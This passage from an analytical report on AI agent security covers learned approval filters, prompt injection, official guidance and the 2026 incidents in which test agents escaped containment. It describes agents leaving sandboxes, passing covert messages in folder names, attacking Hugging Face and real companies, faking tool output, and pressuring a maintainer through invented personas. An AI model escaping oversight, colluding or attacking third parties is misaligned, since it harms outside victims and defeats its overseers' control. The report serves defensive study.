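In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most of these prompts with a learned filter, called auto mode, as the default on several of its paid plans. The filter blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%. The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, so having people review every command as well would have raised the total to 943.

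Here, a model-dependent defence works much better than a nominally independent check by a person, but it still only delays dangerous actions. If the filter blocks three actions in a row, Claude Code returns to asking the user. If each of three dangerous attempts had an independent 11% chance of getting past the filter, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 30%. This is only an illustration, because a real agent's attempts wouldn't be independent. It might repeat the same blocked command or learn from each refusal.

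The filter sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages and files the agent has read, so text planted there can't reach it directly. An attacker can still influence the actions the agent proposes. In an earlier test on real cases, the filter usually detected the danger in the actions it wrongly allowed, but mistakenly classified them as authorised by the user. For example, a request to clean up some proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

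In an outside evaluation, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models using auto mode. However, the testers had optimised the attacks against an older model, so the result provides little evidence about adaptive attacks.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. This may work if approval requests are rare and informative. Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than concern about safety, but they suggest that people do read plans. A company could therefore send fewer, more informative approval requests and use fixed rules to block the actions it never wants to allow.

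### What official and industry guidance relies on

The US government asked companies and researchers in 2026 how to secure agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-5, reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that security concerns hold back adoption. Commenters also agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting. The report summarises these views broadly and doesn't settle whether model behaviour can serve as a boundary.

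Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, an outside summary of the same responses, reports that Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum all want at least one deterministic (fixed-rule) layer outside the model, and that the responses reject "the model will refuse" as a control. Most of the responses don't want an entirely new set of standards. The institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that the most common request was for NIST to extend its existing security frameworks to cover agents.

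In a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C argues that they can't fully fix it in a language model. A designer should therefore assume that an attacker may be able to use every tool the model can call.

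The post therefore prioritises fixed limits on the system's actions. It describes model-level measures, such as marking which text is data, as ways to "make it harder" for an attacker, and warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection completely. It also recommends logging failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker's early attempts.

David C also likes the simple rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Like Dongol's fence, the rule would stop Anna's assistant from sending Tom the contract once it had opened the notes. The post suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for an organisation that can't tolerate the risk that remains after such measures.

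The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is more concerned about usefulness. Its June 2026 brief recommends limits on tools and actions that no text in the model's context can override, and advises against relying on detection alone. But it warns that fixed limits alone may not properly balance security and usefulness, and suggests adding classifiers. It also recommends that a person confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions, but concedes that people who click through prompts may create only "the illusion of oversight".

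For higher-risk uses, the brief describes a proposal that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Anna's assistant has all three. Removing any one of them would prevent the planted note from getting the contract to a stranger, but would also prevent the assistant from doing its job. A less drastic option in the brief is to allow outgoing email only to approved recipients.

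The Forum, the British post and the responses to NIST therefore all treat good model behaviour as a supplement to other limits. Their agreement is not fully independent. The British post links to the experiments in which Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences, and thanks Rehberger, who found most of the eleven attacks. Some responses to NIST also cite adaptive attacks with success rates above 90%, probably from the same experiments.

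Products rely on models more than this guidance recommends. In auto mode, for example, there are actions the filter should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. But the filter is a learned model that has to recognise these actions, so the restriction depends on a model's judgement unless the user adds a sandbox or other fixed rules.

### Should agents stay out of sensitive work?

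The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, thinks that agents should not be used at all for some tasks. Two of its researchers, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, attacked agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI that were doing defensive security work. In the attack, a user asks the agent to check an untrusted open-source project for security problems, and instructions hidden in the project make the agent run the attacker's commands on the user's computer. The agents' safeguards didn't stop the attack.

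AI Now therefore advises organisations not to use agents in cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. More generally, it advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data and can run arbitrary code, reach security-critical systems or inform safety-critical decisions. It agrees with David C that changes to the model won't solve the problem, but it also doubts that human oversight or limits on the agent's autonomy will.

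The experiments on approval support AI Now's doubts about oversight. The evidence against external limits is weaker, because one successful attack on standard products doesn't show that a tighter boundary would fail. A company could run the check on a disposable computer that holds no secrets and can't reach the rest of its network. The attacker's commands would then achieve little, as long as the isolation held.

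AI Now's concern about decisions is harder to answer. The hidden text could tell the agent to report that the project is safe, and the company might then install it. No sandbox would prevent this, because the agent is supposed to write a report. A company can test any flaw the agent reports, but to reduce the risk, it shouldn't install software just because the agent found nothing wrong.

Excluding agents from cyber defence puts defenders at a disadvantage, because agents are good at finding flaws and attackers can use them too. People can also confirm and fix a flaw without trusting the model that found it. The case for exclusion is much stronger when an agent would control physical equipment, such as that in a power station, where a wrong action could do irreversible damage before anyone had time to check it.

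## The containment failures of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that agents had attacked real companies or people during hacking tests. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block help with hacking so that they could measure the models' full abilities. Most of the protection therefore had to come from outside the model. OpenAI had built a barrier between its agents and the internet, Anthropic wrongly believed it had one, and UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

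### The package service at OpenAI

In OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, agents attack programs that contain security flaws. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving secret data, called a flag. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without a direct connection to the internet. But agents often need to install software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal package service, JFrog's Artifactory, which fetched packages from the internet for them. Many sandboxes shared one login to this service.

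Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among these 198. The agents rarely gave up when the intended approach failed. They looked for other approaches, and the package service was one of the few things they could reach.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves a note in the package service asking for a missing file, and others soon do the same |
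| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the service |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator control of the service |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and staff trace it to ExploitGym but let the test continue |
| July 5–6 | After the service crashes, staff discover the compromise, rebuild the service and close the known holes |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again, through a different and previously unknown flaw |
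| July 10 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face logins on the internet and shares them |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity in its own systems and starts stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents inferred that it might hold material about their test. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

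The repair of July 5 and 6 blocked the old route. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on July 6, but 35 hours later an agent got through another way. OpenAI had closed particular holes in a complicated service, but the agents could still send requests to it, and it could still contact the internet.

An episode on July 9 illustrates why complete mediation matters. An agent broke out of its sandbox into the surrounding virtual machine and tried to connect directly to the internet. The network controls correctly blocked that attempt, but they did not stop the agent from then getting out through the package service.

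OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents separate from one another. Before the repair, the agents exchanged messages in files stored on the package service. Afterwards, they wrote messages into folder names, which required only the permissions they used to install packages. This is a covert channel like Lampson's file locks, except that a folder name carries far more than one bit at a time.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the messages at OpenAI's invitation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it, although they recognised that it was outside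 their task.

The agents shared a message board, so their failures were far from independent. A flaw that only one agent in a thousand could find was enough to let all of them out, whereas without the board it would have let out only one in a thousand. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others.

### Why the alarms didn't help

A barrier that only delays an intruder works only if somebody responds in time, and OpenAI had several chances to respond. The table shows how much time was left at each one before 04:38 UTC on July 11, when the agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems.

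| Warning | Time left | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26, an internal team sees messages between agents and forbidden internet access | About 45 days | No response that ended the behaviour |
| June 27, an alarm about scanning of the internal network | About 2 weeks | Staff decide that the test need not stop |
| July 5, an alarm after the package service crashes | About 5 days | Staff repair the service, and tests resume on July 7 |
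| July 19, an alarm about unusual use of internal accounts | None, since the intrusion had ended six days earlier | Staff start stopping the tests after 5 hours 34 minutes |

The last response was fairly quick. If an alarm had gone off when agents reached the internet on July 8 and staff had reacted at the same speed, they would have begun stopping the tests about 71 hours before Hugging Face lost any data. The barrier gave OpenAI enough time to respond, but after July 8 nobody knew that a response was needed.

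More alarms alone might not have been enough. On June 27, the responders already knew that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other systems, but they still let the test run. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. It reports that the present system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That would have given them enough time to respond, but an alert during the breach might have come too late. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or roughly five a minute. The agents went from running code on a single worker to having administrator access across several groups of servers in less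 than 13 hours.

### A barrier that existed only in the prompt

Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which its models might have had internet access, and on July 30 it reported three incidents. In August, it found a fourth, from January, among transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

In all four incidents, the model was told in its prompt it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The same outside partner had built all the tests, which used fictional targets. The prompts didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

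| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and used a login leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into other people's accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
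| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task |

A sentence in a prompt can't block a connection. This one may have made things worse, because a model that trusts it has reason to conclude that any website it reaches is part of the simulation. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic at first accepted this explanation but later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop may have been due to chance, since it continued the attack in most re-runs.

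Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Before each run, a program could have tried to load a public web page from inside the sandbox and cancelled the run if the page loaded. This check would probably have caught the mistake, and it doesn't require knowing what the model believes.

Better training has helped less. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. If ten runs were independent, a 30% rate would still give a 97% chance of at least one harmful run. Anthropic still wants its models to behave well when the infrastructure fails, and these incidents are a good argument for wanting both secure infrastructure and well-behaved models.

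### Internet access by design

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking test with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. One of those runs used GPT-5.6 Sol and accounted for two of the actions. The other nine used Mythos 5, which took such actions in 21% of its 43 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project. It used several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left instructions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, that let later agents reuse its accounts. These agents, like those at OpenAI, had separate sandboxes but could all reach the same place outside them.

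None of the agents broke out of its sandbox, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reports. This is only weak evidence that the sandboxes were strong, because agents with internet access have less reason to break out. Willison was surprised that the institute had used no network sandboxing, and found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given that and the disabled filters.

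AISI had opened the connection so that agents could download tools. It had considered the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, partly because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. In effect, the institute was relying on the models' good behaviour to limit what they did with the open connection.

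The unauthorised actions began on July 25 but triggered no alarm until July 28, when a general security monitor detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour. By then, whether the malicious code got into the project had depended on the judgement of a maintainer who had not agreed to take part in the test.

### What outsiders can't learn from the reports

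Most of the public evidence about these incidents comes from the organisations whose tests went wrong. METR's investigation is partly independent, but its three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI. They couldn't query the model that did most of the damage, and their agreement excluded assessing the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

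METR and OpenAI also differ on two important points. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the output of a tool, while OpenAI states that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This second difference matters because a monitor is of little use if the agent can edit those logs. METR and OpenAI may have been describing different records, but outsiders can't check.

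The incident rates are also hard to compare. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, while ten runs out of 122 is about one in twelve. Much of this difference must come from what each organisation counted. Anthropic included every transcript in which internet access seemed possible, whether or not the connection was open, whereas all of the institute's runs had internet access.

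Above all, the reports can't be used to estimate how often a well-built boundary holds, because an agent that fails to get past one and gives up seldom prompts an incident report. The known cases were discovered through a crash, unusual traffic, a victim's announcement or a later search, and an agent that left fewer signs might have escaped notice. The tests also ran without the usual filters, so they are a poor guide to how often a product like Anna's assistant would behave this way.

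### Barriers that depend on a lack of skill

A sandbox with an undiscovered flaw is safe only while the models inside lack the skill to find it. In December 2026, UK AISI published a test in which that skill appeared between one generation of models and the next.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that a security company helped build the network and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The agent starts without a login, on a machine connected to the network, and has to take control of the company's research systems.

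| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The run counts come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), which adds that an unrelated fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Twelve successes in 12 runs is a small sample, but it gives 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions.

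If the institute had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have correctly recorded that no model had ever broken the network, but only because that model's skill was limited. The network's designers had expected it to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

Several conditions favoured the attacker. The models' safeguards against hacking were off. The machines ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI responded to incidents. A Windows feature that helps protect passwords was off because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the agents pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer ones.

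A real company might be easier or harder to attack. The simulated one was small, with no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that most companies have, but it also had no cloud-based security tools. The test had no security team either. A team that noticed an early step and responded within an hour or two might have stopped a typical 15-hour run.

A company network also differs from a sandbox in that it has to provide employees with logins, shared files and remote administration, and an attacker can try to exploit each of these services. A sandbox can offer far fewer. The result is therefore stronger evidence that companies are vulnerable to attackers with such models than that every sandbox is vulnerable. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says the progress of these models changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

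On Irregular's tests of complete attacks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%, up from its predecessor's 27%, but solved none of the Elite challenges. The targets in those challenges may have no usable flaw, or they may have one that the next model will find. More failed attacks can't show which is true, just as a tiger team's failure to break into a system couldn't in 1972.

### Can anyone contain a capable model?

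One conclusion from these failures is that nobody can contain a sufficiently capable model. Any environment useful enough to work in contains a lot of software, and that software has flaws. The agents at OpenAI found several previously unknown flaws in a single service within three weeks, and closing one route delayed them by about a day and a half. If the next generation of models is better at finding and using such flaws, a sandbox is another defence that only delays them.

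*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes the opposite view, that the escapes at OpenAI happened because the boundaries were badly built. One way to check this, at least for the three organisations that had incidents, is to compare their boundaries with the requirements for a guarantee that holds whatever the model does.

| Requirement | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software enforces a rule about internet access | Yes, for direct connections | No, the prompt only stated one | No, access was open |
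| Every route passes through the check | No, the package service went around it | No | No |
| The parts that must work are few and simple | No, they included a complex shared service | The incidents didn't test this | The incidents didn't test this |
| The agents can't change the limits | No, on July 19 they gained control of network settings | The incidents didn't test this | The incidents didn't test this |

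In the incidents at Anthropic and UK AISI, there was nothing between the agents and the internet, so they are not evidence that good containment fails. In the more informative OpenAI case, agents defeated real barriers by exploiting previously unknown flaws. But they also used a shared login, a service that could contact the internet for them and, on July 19, a publicly known operating system flaw that OpenAI had not yet fixed on the machine involved.

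A stricter design could have given the agents a read-only copy of approved packages, which a separate machine updated from outside. The agents couldn't have left notes in that copy, and even with complete control of it, they would have needed a flaw somewhere else to reach the internet. However, they also couldn't have installed unapproved packages, which would have spoiled some of the tests.

This defence of containment can become impossible to disprove, because after any escape somebody can find a requirement that the builders failed to meet. It is also worrying that organisations with this much expertise made such basic mistakes. If they can't meet the requirements, most companies probably won't either, so it matters little to them whether containment is possible in principle.

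A fair test would fix the requirements in advance. The builders would publish the boundary's code and list all their assumptions, and then the strongest available model would attack the boundary with a large budget. Zero Energy came closest, but it simulated an ordinary company rather than a minimal sandbox. None of the 2026 cases involved a boundary on the scale of seL4, with a few thousand lines of verified code and no general-purpose service within the agent's reach. The cases therefore do not establish that every boundary can be broken, or that one this small would hold in practice.

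### Controls that don't fail together

OpenAI concludes that no single control should count as fully reliable. Each security goal needs several independent controls, some to prevent an attack, some to detect it and some to limit the damage. An attacker then has to defeat all of them.

OpenAI now runs high-risk code in virtual machines and restricts the code's network access both at the sandbox and in the surrounding infrastructure. It has removed the package service from the research sandboxes. Work in those sandboxes can no longer reach the live internet, even indirectly, though some of it can use a service that stores copies of web pages. The company is also adding tripwires, decoys that no legitimate program would touch, and a way to shut down a whole category of tests at once.

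Two separate programs may not be independent controls, because a single break-in can help an attacker defeat both. On July 19, agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's storage services, including keys to the package service and credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. This gave them material for attacking both prevention and detection. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents disabled the monitoring, and its alarm had already gone off that day. A designer can look for this problem by asking, for each account, key and machine, which controls would fail if an attacker took it over.

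Controls that use models can be useful additional layers. OpenAI found that its product's standing instructions and surrounding software could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have done so, and each could have shared whatever it found.

Monitors can also share a weakness with the model they watch. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's written claim that its environment was simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. A network rule would have applied regardless of the model's explanation.

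Independent controls also need repeated testing, because a harmless-looking change can open a gap between them. OpenAI plans to have its own models attack its research environments regularly. This should find many mistakes, but only those the attacking models are skilled enough to find. When a company trains a stronger model and is about to put it in the sandbox, that model may be the first one able to find the remaining holes.
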